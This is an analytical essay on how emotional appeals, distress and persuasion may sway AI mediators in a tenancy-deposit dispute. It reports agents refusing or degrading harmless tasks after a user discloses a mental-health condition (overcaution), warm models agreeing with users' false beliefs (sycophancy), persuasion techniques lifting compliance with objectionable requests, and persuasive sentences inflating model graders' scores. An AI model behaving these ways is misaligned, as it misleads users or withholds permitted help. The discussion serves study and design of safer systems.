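The tenant might add that she volunteers at a food bank. Ok, Qian and colleagues (2020) studied this combination of claimed suffering and claimed virtue in *Signaling Virtuous Victimhood as Indicators of Dark Triad Personalities*. In three studies, they found that it could lead other people to give resources without expecting anything back. In one of these studies, participants read about someone in need and said how much they would help. According to Bates, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Virtuous victimhood as a Dark Triad resource transfer strategy*, participants were most willing to help victims who also seemed virtuous, such as a person shot at a school rather than at a strip club.

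Ok and colleagues then asked people how often they told others about their disadvantages. Those with stronger "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) reported doing so more often, even after the researchers controlled for demographic and socioeconomic differences. High scorers were also more likely to cheat.

The link with personality has held up so far. Bates and colleagues repeated the fifth study, which had used 300 Americans, with 750 British adults and a preregistered plan, and again found that narcissism and Machiavellianism predicted the signalling. They found the same in another 750 people with a different measure of victimhood, with standardised coefficients of 0.41 for narcissism and 0.22 for Machiavellianism. However, they did not retest whether the signals bring in resources, which matters more to a mediator. The personality link also rests on self-reports,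 and it cannot identify a false claim. Ok and colleagues, quoted by PsyPost, a psychology news site, "strongly caution against" assuming that everyone who signals in this way has such traits.

Claiming to be a victim can also harm a person's reputation with a human audience. In four studies with 1,430 participants in total, Aquino, Thau and colleagues (2025), in *The reputational consequences of victim signaling*, found that observers judged people who spoke about their suffering more harshly than people in similar circumstances who did not, seeing them as having darker personalities and as less desirable to deal with. But honest and dishonest claimants both face this harm, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. It may even silence more honest people than liars, if manipulative people care less about what others think.

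### The case for believing people

None of these studies measured how often people in real disputes invent distress. Most distress in disputes is probably sincere. Someone who may lose £400 just before paying the deposit on a new flat has good reason to be upset, and Friedman and colleagues thought it more plausible that their eBay users were really angry than that they were faking it. Bates and colleagues, who take strategic signalling seriously, also cite earlier research in which genuine victims often avoided drawing attention to the fact that they were victims.

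When a party claims distress and asks for a procedural accommodation, wrongly refusing it often does more harm than wrongly granting it. Suppose that giving extra time to a tenant who doesn't need it costs the landlord £10 in inconvenience, while refusing it to a tenant who does need it costs her £200 because she can't produce her evidence. The mediator should then grant the time whenever the chance that the claim is genuine exceeds 10/210, or about 5%. Even if every tenant claimed to be distressed and only 10% were, the mediator should still grant it. Demanding a doctor's letter from every tenant would mostly delay the people the accommodation is meant to help.

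When the mediator proposes a settlement figure, it doesn't need to judge whether the tenant's panic attacks are real, because even real ones are no reason to change the figure.

Theory cannot establish whether a particular model rewards a claim of distress. The calculations here assume a gain, but the true gain could be £40, zero or negative. The tenant can't find out from a single dispute. A letting agent with hundreds of disputes on the same platform could try different wordings and compare the settlements. One model may handle all of those disputes, so a phrase that works once is likely to work again. If such a phrase exists, frequent users like the letting agent are probably better placed to discover it than vulnerable people are.

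## Stated distress and self-harm: developers' rules and disclosure tests

When the tenant wrote "if I lose this money I'm finished", she may have meant only that she would be broke. But a language model could take it as a hint that she might harm herself, and developers train models to respond firmly to such hints. They designed those responses for a conversation with one user, so it isn't obvious how those responses would affect a dispute that also involves a landlord.

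### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI describes it as partly a target and does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly. A model must not encourage or enable self-harm. It should tell the user that they are not alone, and urge anyone in imminent danger to get help at once. The same rules apply when a user only hints at self-harm. In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an everyday item that could be dangerous to someone at risk. The approved reply expresses concern and suggests a crisis line, without answering the shopping question.

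For less acute distress, the model should acknowledge the user's feelings and, where appropriate, encourage them to seek support. It should avoid diagnoses and unrealistic reassurance, and "never change or quit the conversation". It should also affirm the user's feelings without affirming baseless beliefs. A mediator needs to do much the same, for example by recognising that the tenant is frightened without agreeing that the landlord is cruel.

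OpenAI ranks these rules by authority. The self-harm rule is at the "root" level, which nobody can override. The rule on ordinary mental-health conversations is at the "user" level, which ranks below instructions from the company that builds a service on the model. A mediation company could therefore probably tell the model to be brisk about panic attacks, but not to ignore a suicidal message. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later updates to the Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. They describe new guidance on teenagers and smaller edits, but no change to the adult rules on self-harm.

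Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), relies more on judgment. The Decoder reports Anthropic's argument that a rigid rule, such as always recommending professional help on emotional topics, can backfire because Claude might become more focused on following rules than on helping people. The constitution is stricter about emergencies. A news article, *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*, quotes its instruction that Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a human life is at risk.

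California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations and exempts bots used only for customer service. It probably doesn't cover a platform that only handles deposit disputes, but it might cover a general chatbot that a couple asks to mediate their separation.

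Anthropic has published a protocol of this kind for Claude. When a concern reaches the company from outside, such as through another person's report, Anthropic assesses how specific and imminent the risk is. But Partnership on AI (2026), an organisation of AI companies and other groups, reports that the industry has not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or what response is appropriate.

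### How often models comply

The main compliance rates come from the developers' own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports tests of an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. The model responded as OpenAI wanted in 91% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. The rate rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, and from 50% to 97% for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to make the model fail, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use.

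An automated system graded those replies against OpenAI's definitions, so the 91% measures how often the model followed OpenAI's policy. Clinicians might well approve of a different share. When they rated model responses, they agreed with one another about which were desirable only 71 to 77% of the time.

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes similar measures, including a classifier that looks for signs of risk and a banner with crisis resources. A summary of the post on another site, *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025), reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.7%. These rates are not fairly comparable with OpenAI's 91%, because the two companies used different messages and standards.

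OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to catch risks that emerge gradually, by considering earlier warning signs when it answers a later, apparently ordinary request, according to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the number of remaining failures is unknown. A mediator trained this way might treat the tenant's question about carpet prices differently because of something she wrote an hour earlier.

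Outside tests are less detailed but broadly support the developers on the clearest cases. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, found that Claude offers crisis resources when testers signal self-harm and "holds firm" when they push back or try to change the subject. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports a study that asked each of three chatbots 30 questions, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the questions clinicians considered very low risk, and no chatbot directly answered the very high-risk ones. But the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the levels in the middle. "I'm finished" falls in that middle range, so the tenant can't predict what response she would get.

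### Four responses and a second party

In a mediation, each of the four protective responses (softening, referral, refusal and handover) could affect the negotiation.

Softening is the mildest response, and developers also encourage it by training models to be warm in general. OpenAI's ban on unrealistic reassurance implies that softening should change only the wording, but this is hard with bad news. Suppose an adjudicator would probably award the landlord £400, but the mediator tells the tenant that the result is hard to predict, and she comes away expecting £280. She would give up another £50 to avoid the wait, so she will let him keep £330 at most, but he wants at least £350. They go to adjudication, where she loses £400 and has to wait as well. If the landlord also reads the vague forecast and believes it, the mistake may instead benefit her.

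Referring a person in distress to outside help should not affect the terms of the agreement if only that person sees the referral. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that ChatGPT refers people in the UK who express suicidal intent to Samaritans, a helpline. If a mediator posts that number for a tenant in a thread her landlord can read, he learns that the mediator considers her at risk. He might give in out of alarm, or decide that she will sign anything to end the dispute. OpenAI has a root-level rule that a model dealing with several parties should by default treat information as confidential unless someone has marked it as shareable. The mediator can follow that rule only if the platform gives it a private channel to each party.

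Refusal can stall the session. After the tenant says "I'm finished", a mediator might stop discussing the carpet and keep referring her to the helpline, however often she asks about the money. Common Sense Media counts that persistence as a strength, and it is one if she is in danger. If she only meant her finances, she has to convince the mediator that she is safe before the mediation can continue. The mediator may also misjudge which response she needs. Common Sense Media found that Claude often failed to balance giving teenagers information, listening to them and referring them elsewhere, and a mediator has to do this while running a negotiation.

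A handover often doesn't bring a trained person into the chat. OpenAI has routed sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations to a different model. Anthropic points Claude users to Koko, a nonprofit that helps people write a safety plan, but under the arrangement in Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, Koko receives nothing from the conversation. A mediation platform would have to provide a trained person, and both parties would have to wait. A wait until Monday would hurt a tenant who needs the money by Friday much more than it would hurt the landlord.

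### When disclosure costs the person who discloses

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested how agents respond when a user mentions a mental health condition but asks for nothing on account of it. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as web search. Yildirim used AgentHarm, a benchmark whose 176 tasks come in harmful and harmless versions. Eight models received the tasks with no personal information, with a short biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels, or with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

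GPT-4o, which did not see the biography, graded how fully each agent completed its task. A second check recorded whether the agent refused at any point. On harmless tasks, a higher score means better service, and several models scored lower when given more information about the user.

| Model and measure (harmless tasks) | No biography | Biography | Biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, score | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |
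| GPT-5.2, tasks refused | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, score | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, tasks refused | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, score | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, tasks refused | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |

For these three models, the ordinary biography accounts for more than half of the fall in score, so a user who only chats about their job and hobbies may also get worse service. GPT-5.2 lost another 3.8 points after the disclosure but refused only one more task in 176, so most of that loss came without a visible refusal.

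Yildirim corrected the results for testing eight models, because some differences would otherwise look significant by chance. Compared with no biography, the biography with the disclosure significantly lowered scores on harmless tasks for five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and the three Claude models. Refusals rose significantly only for Opus (by 18.2 points) and Haiku (by 13.1). When Yildirim isolated the disclosure by comparing the biographies with and without it, no change in scores or refusals remained significant after the correction for any model.

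The disclosure may still have had an effect. All eight models scored lower on harmless tasks after it, by an average of 3.1 points, and Opus dropped the most, by 6.2 points. These results aren't independent, because the models faced the same tasks and some come from the same developer, but a small real effect seems more likely than none.

On harmful tasks, a lower score is safer. DeepSeek 3.2's score fell from 38.9% to 32.1% with the biography and 29.2% with the disclosure, while its refusal rate rose from 47.7% to 56.8% and then 61.9%. Again, the disclosure had no significant effect of its own after correction. A further condition added text meant to discourage refusals, and there the disclosure did not reliably protect against misuse.

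Yildirim then tested whether any health disclosure would do the same. Three of the models, DeepSeek 3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received versions in which the user had "a physical disability" or "a chronic health condition". Neither version significantly changed scores on harmless tasks compared with the plain biography. The mental health sentence significantly lowered DeepSeek's score, by 3.6 points, and Sonnet's, by 5.0.

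The same drops were not significant in the main analysis. The correction roughly multiplies a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the disclosure had no effect) by the number of tests, then divides it by its rank, counting from the smallest. DeepSeek's p-value ranked third of eight in the main analysis, so the corrected value was 0.030 × 8/3 = 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. In the smaller analysis it ranked second of three, and the corrected value was 0.028 × 3/2 = 0.042, below the limit. Whether the drop is significant therefore depends on how many models Yildirim included in the correction. In direct comparisons between the health disclosures on harmless tasks, only one difference in score remained significant. DeepSeek scored 3.7 points higher for a chronic condition than for a mental health condition. On harmful tasks, the disclosure that significantly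 lowered DeepSeek's score was the physical disability. The evidence that models respond differently to mental health than to other health disclosures is therefore weak.

The cause is also unclear. The models may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and become more cautious, a separate safety filter may respond to the words, or the biography may distract from the task. Yildirim does not claim that stigma explains the results, though earlier research found that language models can reproduce stereotypes about mental illness.

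AgentHarm's harmless tasks are counterparts of harmful ones, which may make models warier than a dispute over a carpet would. The experiment also involved no opponents or requests for sympathy. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a protective response favours the person who receives it. A tenant who mentions her panic disorder might find that the mediator does less to organise her evidence or declines to estimate what an adjudicator would award, while the landlord, who mentioned nothing about his health, gets full help. Her disclosure would then have weakened her position, even if the mediator's messages to her were all kind.

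### Suspending talks without moving the terms

A mediator can respond fully to an emergency without changing the terms if it keeps the emergency separate from the negotiation. Suppose the tenant writes privately that she doesn't want to be alive. The mediator should reply privately, without mentioning the deposit, and give her the means to reach help. It then tells both parties that talks will resume on Thursday at ten. This notice should look the same as any other, so the landlord can't infer the reason from it. Pausing the negotiation this way also fits OpenAI's rule against quitting the conversation, because the mediator is still talking to the tenant.

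The platform then freezes the offers. Suppose the landlord's £380 settlement offer expires at midnight. If it lapses, the tenant loses the chance to accept it because of a crisis, but if it stays open until Thursday, she gets three more days to look for something better while he remains bound. Under a fairer freeze, neither party can accept an offer during the pause, and each can confirm or withdraw their last offer before talks resume. The mediator should also check that both still want to continue and feel able to.

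Pausing the platform's deadlines does not extend those of the deposit scheme. If a scheme deadline is close, the parties may need to file their papers during the pause. The landlord must also remain free to leave the mediation.

When talks resume, the mediator still has the tenant's message in its conversation history, so a three-day pause won't help if it has learned to let earlier distress affect later answers. A safer design gives the evidence and offers to a separate copy of the model that hasn't seen the message. If the crisis produced a relevant fact, such as a hospital stay that explains her late photographs, someone can pass on only the dates. The tester can then compare the figures the two copies propose, and a difference would suggest that the message affected the first copy.

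Some pauses will be false alarms. OpenAI accepts that to catch a useful share of real cases, it must tolerate some false positives. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The rate may be higher among people in disputes about money or housing. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 mediations involve a real emergency, and that the mediator flags all 5, along with 2% of the others. It would pause about 25 mediations, 20 of them unnecessarily.

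If a three-day pause costs the opponent £15 in inconvenience, the 20 false alarms cost £300, or £60 for each real emergency. That seems a fair price for responding to someone who might die. If the mediator also moved the terms £40 in the sender's favour each time, the opponents would lose another £800, and other parties would have a reason to imitate the messages that triggered the concession.

Some pauses cost much more than the average, such as when a small business can't pay its staff until a customer settles an invoice. A customer who wants to pay later could also trigger one pause after another. The platform can limit this by fixing the length of each pause and bringing in a human mediator before it grants a second. It should still give the customer crisis support every time, because someone who has raised a false alarm can be in real danger later.

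The hardest case is a tenant who writes in the shared thread that she will kill herself unless the landlord drops his claim. She may be using the threat to get her way, and she may also mean it. The mediator should treat it as an emergency, stop the talks and leave its £400 assessment of the evidence unchanged. The landlord may immediately offer to return the whole deposit, but his consent would be hardly freer than that of the tenant who gave up everything because she feared her landlord. The mediator should not record a settlement that day. The landlord can make the same offer after the pause if he still wants to.

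## Experiments that add emotion to prompts

Most emotional messages in a deposit dispute will be much milder than a threat of suicide. Since 2023, researchers have tested milder messages by adding an emotional sentence to a task with a known answer and checking whether the model does better or worse. These experiments don't involve bargaining, but they can show whether emotional wording changes a model's conclusions as well as its tone.

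### Encouragement and insults

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues wrote eleven sentences to add to the end of a prompt, a method they called EmotionPrompt. One stated a personal stake: "This is very important to my career." Others encouraged the model or pressed it to check its work ("You'd better be sure"). One only asked for a confidence score and had little emotional content. They tested the sentences on six models and 45 tasks. Of the tasks, 24 came from Instruction Induction, a set of simple exercises such as making a word plural, and 21 came from the harder BIG-Bench. They reported relative gains of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench.

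The 115% is much less impressive than it sounds. It matches the average of two gains in BIG-Bench scores, both calculated from the best-performing sentences. On the scale used, 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. With prompts written by people, the average score rose from 10.16 to 11.92, a gain of 17%. Averaged over all eleven sentences, the gain for these prompts was less than half a point. With prompts written by a program, the score rose from 2.39 to 7.47, a gain of 213% from a very low start.

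In *NegativePrompt*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried ten negative sentences instead. Most belittled the model, as in "Everyone else managed to do it; why can't you?", while a few expressed the user's regret or boredom. The researchers claimed gains of 12.89% and 46.25% on the same two sets of tasks, but these figures also match the results of the best sentences. On the simple tasks, with human-written prompts and no worked examples, the average negative sentence lowered the score from 56.08 to 54.37. With five worked examples, it raised the score from 59.47 to 64.15.

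Picking the best of several noisy scores produces a gain even when none of the sentences has any effect. If the scores of eleven useless sentences varied at random with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 3 points above the average.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, recalculated the EmotionPrompt results using the average sentence and found a gain of 4.42% on BIG-Bench. They then ran their own test with six models and 750 hand-checked questions, adding a randomly chosen EmotionPrompt sentence to each question. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), the largest average change was about 2%, for encouragement, and anger made almost no difference.

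### Six emotions and six kinds of question

The tenant's message says how she feels, whereas most of those sentences are about the model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to her case in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, where they put a short first-person sentence before each question and left the question unchanged. GPT-4o wrote the sentences to express happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. A sad one reads "I feel like crying over this mess."

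The researchers tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The effect of emotional prompts on accuracy depended on the kind of question.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Effect of the emotional sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths problems | Within half a point of zero |
| MedQA-US | Medical exam questions | Close to zero |
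| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a short passage | Small |
| OpenBookQA | Common-sense questions | Small, more often a loss |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning of many kinds | Usually small, with occasional drops |
| SocialIQA | People's intentions and reactions in everyday situations | Largest spread, in both directions |

SocialIQA is the benchmark most relevant to mediation, because a mediator also has to work out what people meant and how they will react. But the same emotion could help one model and hurt another, and no emotion was consistently best, so the tenant couldn't conclude from these results that sadness works better than anger, or that either works at all.

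On the medical questions, the researchers tested stronger wording by comparing "I am sad" with "very sad" and "extremely sad", and did the same for the other emotions. Accuracy stayed close to the level without any emotion, and no model suddenly failed at the extreme level.

It didn't seem to matter who wrote the emotional sentences either. Four graduate students wrote them for 250 medical questions, and Qwen3-14B scored about the same with theirs as with GPT-4o's. Only 219 of the questions could be scored, so each was worth almost half a percentage point, and a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

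On the maths problems, Zhao and colleagues also moved the emotional sentence to the middle or end, which made little difference. Paraphrasing the question did much more harm, lowering accuracy for every model and emotion by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Maths problems are sensitive to exact wording, so this may not carry over to disputes. But if a platform rewords angry messages before the mediator reads them, the rewording could distort the facts more than the anger would have.

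The near-zero results have an important limitation for mediation, because most of these questions gave a model that tends to please its user no particular answer to favour. A sad sentence before a maths problem doesn't indicate which answer the user would like, and presumably the user wants the right one. The distressed tenant, however, wants to pay less. Tests that appeal to model graders for pity do give the model a person to favour.

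### Choosing an emotion to suit the question

Zhao and colleagues also built a program, EmotionRL, that picks an emotion for each question. They first ran every training question through the model six times, once per emotion, and recorded r = 1 for a correct answer and r = 0 for a wrong one. Emotion k then got the weight

w(k) = e^(r(k) − m) / [the sum of e^(r(j) − m) over all six emotions j],

where m is the average r for that question. Suppose the model gets a question right only after the fearful and the sad sentence. Each of those emotions gets a weight of 0.29, and each of the other four gets 0.11. A small network learns to predict the weights from the content of the question. For a new question, it picks the emotion with the highest predicted weight, and the model answers once.

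On the five benchmarks tested, EmotionRL did at least as well as the average fixed emotion, and often better. The gains were modest, and beating the average emotion is easier than beating the best one. Still, the result makes sense. If adding a sad sentence to every prompt corrects 3 answers in 100 and spoils 3 others, accuracy stays the same, but adding it only where it helps raises accuracy by 3 points.

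A party to a dispute could do something similar, choosing the wording that gets them the best figure instead of the correct answer. The tenant could describe the dispute to a copy of the same model at home, try twenty versions of her message, and send whichever one led to the lowest payment. An average effect of zero wouldn't protect the landlord, because the tenant would send the version that worked best in her tests.

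However, her test would have the same problem as EmotionPrompt. If the twenty results varied purely by chance, with a standard deviation of £10, the best would look about £19 better than the average, but that advantage would not carry over to the real mediation. She would need to run each version many times to find a difference that isn't due to chance. Her copy would also need the mediator's instructions, which she may not have, and the landlord's replies, which she can only guess. A letting agent who uses the platform often would have to guess less.

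### Models retrained to be warmer

Adding an emotional sentence to a prompt tests how a model responds to emotion, but it can't show whether training for warmth causes the response. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed the training itself in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the warmer replies. All five models had already been through ordinary post-training, so the experiment measured the effect of extra warmth.

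The researchers gave the original and warm versions the same questions on medicine, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and trivia. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions got more wrong on all four:

- 8.6 percentage points more on medicine
- 8.4 on misconceptions
- 5.4 on conspiracy theories
- 4.9 on trivia

After controlling for the model and task, the average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract and a University of Oxford press summary, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, both give 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for plain questions. In an example from the summary, an original model was asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and answered that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm version replied that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

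The researchers then gave each question an extra first-person sentence about the user's emotions, the user's relationship with the model, or the stakes. The gap between the warm and original versions changed as follows.

| Added sentence | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
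| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference | 5.2 |

Sadness widened the gap most, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. The 11.9-point gap is between a warm model and its original version when the user is sad, so it doesn't measure what a user gains or loses by sounding sad. About 4.5 points of that gap (11.9 minus 7.4) depend on both warmth and sadness.

Another test, closer to what the tenant might try, added a wrong belief to the question, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The warm versions' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. The stated belief seems to matter much more than the emotion, although the 12.1-point figure combines sadness with anger and happiness. If mediation works the same way, the tenant might get most of the benefit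 by stating her version of events as plain fact.

A mediation company can also make a model warmer without retraining it, by asking for warmth in the model's standing instructions. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this with Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, accuracy sometimes fell, but less consistently than with retraining. The largest drops, up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when users stated wrong beliefs.

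### What the cold models rule out

Something other than warmth may have caused the extra errors. Retraining a model can make it lose some of what it learned before, whatever the tone of the new replies. The warm versions also wrote shorter answers, and short answers were wrong slightly more often. After Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length, a gap of 6.99 points remained.

To test whether retraining itself raised error rates, they trained cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold versions consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

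This is good evidence that the style of the replies caused the errors in those three models. But cold replies are also more direct than warm ones, and a model that learns to be less direct may become worse at contradicting people. A mediator's operator would have much the same problem either way, but if indirectness is the cause, it could be enough to teach the model to disagree kindly.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that a fair test also needs models trained on the conversations with their original replies. They trained three models in the 7–8 billion parameter range this way. These models often got worse even though the tone of the replies was unchanged, and sometimes they declined more than the models trained on warm replies. Llama's accuracy on maths fell from 39% to 25% after training on the original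 replies, but rose to 41% after training on warm ones. Its accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% after either kind of training. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines mainly to the mismatch between chat conversations and test questions.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on larger models. Their Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on a general knowledge test after warm training, while the larger models held steady, so small models may simply be easier to damage. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations.

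In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained two versions of each model on material closer to the test questions. One version was warm everywhere, while the other was warm only for emotional support and used a firmer or more professional tone elsewhere. The version that was warm everywhere did worse on a test of honesty under pressure in all three model families, scoring 27% against 42%, 22% against 51%, and 55% against 62%. Warmth therefore probably does cause some errors, at least when a model applies it to every subject. How much it adds to the damage that retraining normally does is much less certain for small models than for large ones.

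### From wrong answers to settlement terms

A wrong answer about medicine is different from a bad settlement, but the two are most directly linked when a party holds a false belief about the dispute. Suppose the tenant burnt the carpet by accident and wrongly believes that nobody has to pay for accidents. If the mediator agrees with her, its proposal will leave out the £200 that the evidence supports for the carpet. If a warm mediator made this mistake in 12 more cases out of 100 than a plainer one, the landlord would lose £24 more on average.

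That estimate assumes that the landlord stays silent. In the warmth experiment, nobody else was there to contradict the user's false belief. A landlord can point to the tenancy agreement, and the mediator might then agree with him instead. But he can't correct claims he doesn't see, so the experiment is closer to a case where the tenant messages the mediator privately.

Distress can also make a model less agreeable. Shi and colleagues put sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences before or after 1,664 test questions. Scores on the honesty test rose by 5 to 24 points in all six model versions. In the three Llama versions, desperate sentences raised them most. But accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six versions. The ordinary Llama model dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. A mediator might therefore be more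 candid with a desperate tenant, or it might refer her to a helpline instead of answering her question about carpet prices.

Many of a mediator's choices, such as how much weight to give each side's interests, have no correct answer. *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) included a choice like this. People asked GPT-4o whether a toy company should warn customers about a harmful product when doing so risked the company's collapse and the loss of 200 jobs, then followed up in a neutral tone or with praise, blame or anger. Raters judged that, compared with its responses to neutral users, GPT-4o put less emphasis on the public interest with angry users (2.65 against 3.36) and less on the company's interests with users who blamed GPT-4o (1.08 against 1.78).

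These results are weak. The overall differences between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the paper's abstract attributes the drop in emphasis on the company to anger instead of blame. Participants also wrote their own follow-ups, so angry users may have differed in what they argued for as well as in tone. The emotion was also about GPT-4o's answers, whereas the tenant is upset with her landlord. Still, the experiment suggests that emotion could slightly shift a model's answers to questions of priority even where it barely changes accuracy on factual questions.

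Nearly all of these tests used a single message, while a mediation may last for hours. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, over longer conversations. The models were often sycophantic and rarely cold, and 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. This is partly because most replies in a long conversation come after the first, but a test that stops after one message would still miss nearly all of these failures.

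An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in *FIGS*, so operators have a fairly simple way to limit it. The same instruction also made most of the models colder towards users who deserved support. A mediator with that instruction might be less likely to accept the tenant's mistake about accidental damage, but also less likely to acknowledge her anger if the landlord really had entered her flat without notice.

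## Persuasion techniques and moral appeals tested on models

Besides sounding upset, the tenant could claim that a surveyor agrees with her, that most people would return the money, or that the mediator accepted the same argument last week. A persuasion taxonomy sorts such techniques by why they tend to work, which lets researchers test them one at a time.

Aristotle's taxonomy has three categories. *Logos* persuades through reasons and evidence, *pathos* through the audience's emotions, and *ethos* through the speaker's character and credibility. The tenant's panic attacks are pathos, while "I have never missed a rent payment" would be ethos. The psychologist Robert Cialdini has a longer list of seven principles, each based on a common social habit:

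- Authority: people defer to experts and officials.
- Commitment: people who have agreed to one thing tend to agree to similar things later.
- Liking: people cooperate with those who praise or resemble them.
- Reciprocity: people return favours.
- Scarcity: people value what may soon run out.
- Social proof: people copy what others do.
- Unity: people favour members of their own group, such as family.

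Pity isn't on Cialdini's list of persuasion principles, so experiments based on the list provide little evidence about how models respond to distress. They do show how much ordinary social pressure can change a model's behavior.

### Requests that a model should refuse

Zeng and colleagues (2024) used a persuasion taxonomy to weaken models' refusals. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of Cialdini's principles of persuasion in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. The model complied with objectionable requests 33.3% of the time without persuasion and 72.0% with it.

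The effect was smaller in the team's follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), which covered 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. These are reasoning models, which work through a request in writing before they answer. Persuasion raised compliance to 51.3%, from 35.3% with control messages of similar length and tone. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of these increases were statistically significant. Commitment had the largest effect (from 47% to 83%), while liking and reciprocity each added about 7 percentage points. Meincke and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the principles, because the results depended heavily on how they worded each one.

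A mediator also has to refuse some requests. If the landlord has privately admitted that he would take £350, the tenant would like to know that, and social pressure might make the mediator more likely to tell her. But the researchers chose requests that the models sometimes refused and sometimes granted, where persuasion can have the most effect. A mediator that almost never reveals confidences may be much harder to persuade. Compliance is also a different outcome from a settlement figure, and experiments with model judges come closer to measuring the latter.

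### Pity on a maths test

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares pieces of text. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a persuasive sentence could raise a judge's score for incorrect solutions. They took up to 100 questions from each of six maths benchmarks and had GPT-4o write a flawed solution to each. Fourteen models scored every solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. The addition didn't change the mathematics, so a fair judge would have given both versions the same score.

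The table covers the four judges in the main results (Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) on six benchmarks each, for 24 cases per technique.

| Technique | Category | What the added sentence does | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Logos | Claims that the judge approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% |
| Majority | Logos | Claims that 93% of people agree | 11 | 1.41% |
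| Reciprocity | Pathos | Points to the writer's effort and asks for fairness in return | 23 | 2.34% |
| Flattery | Pathos | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% |
| Pity | Pathos | Pleads sincere effort or difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |
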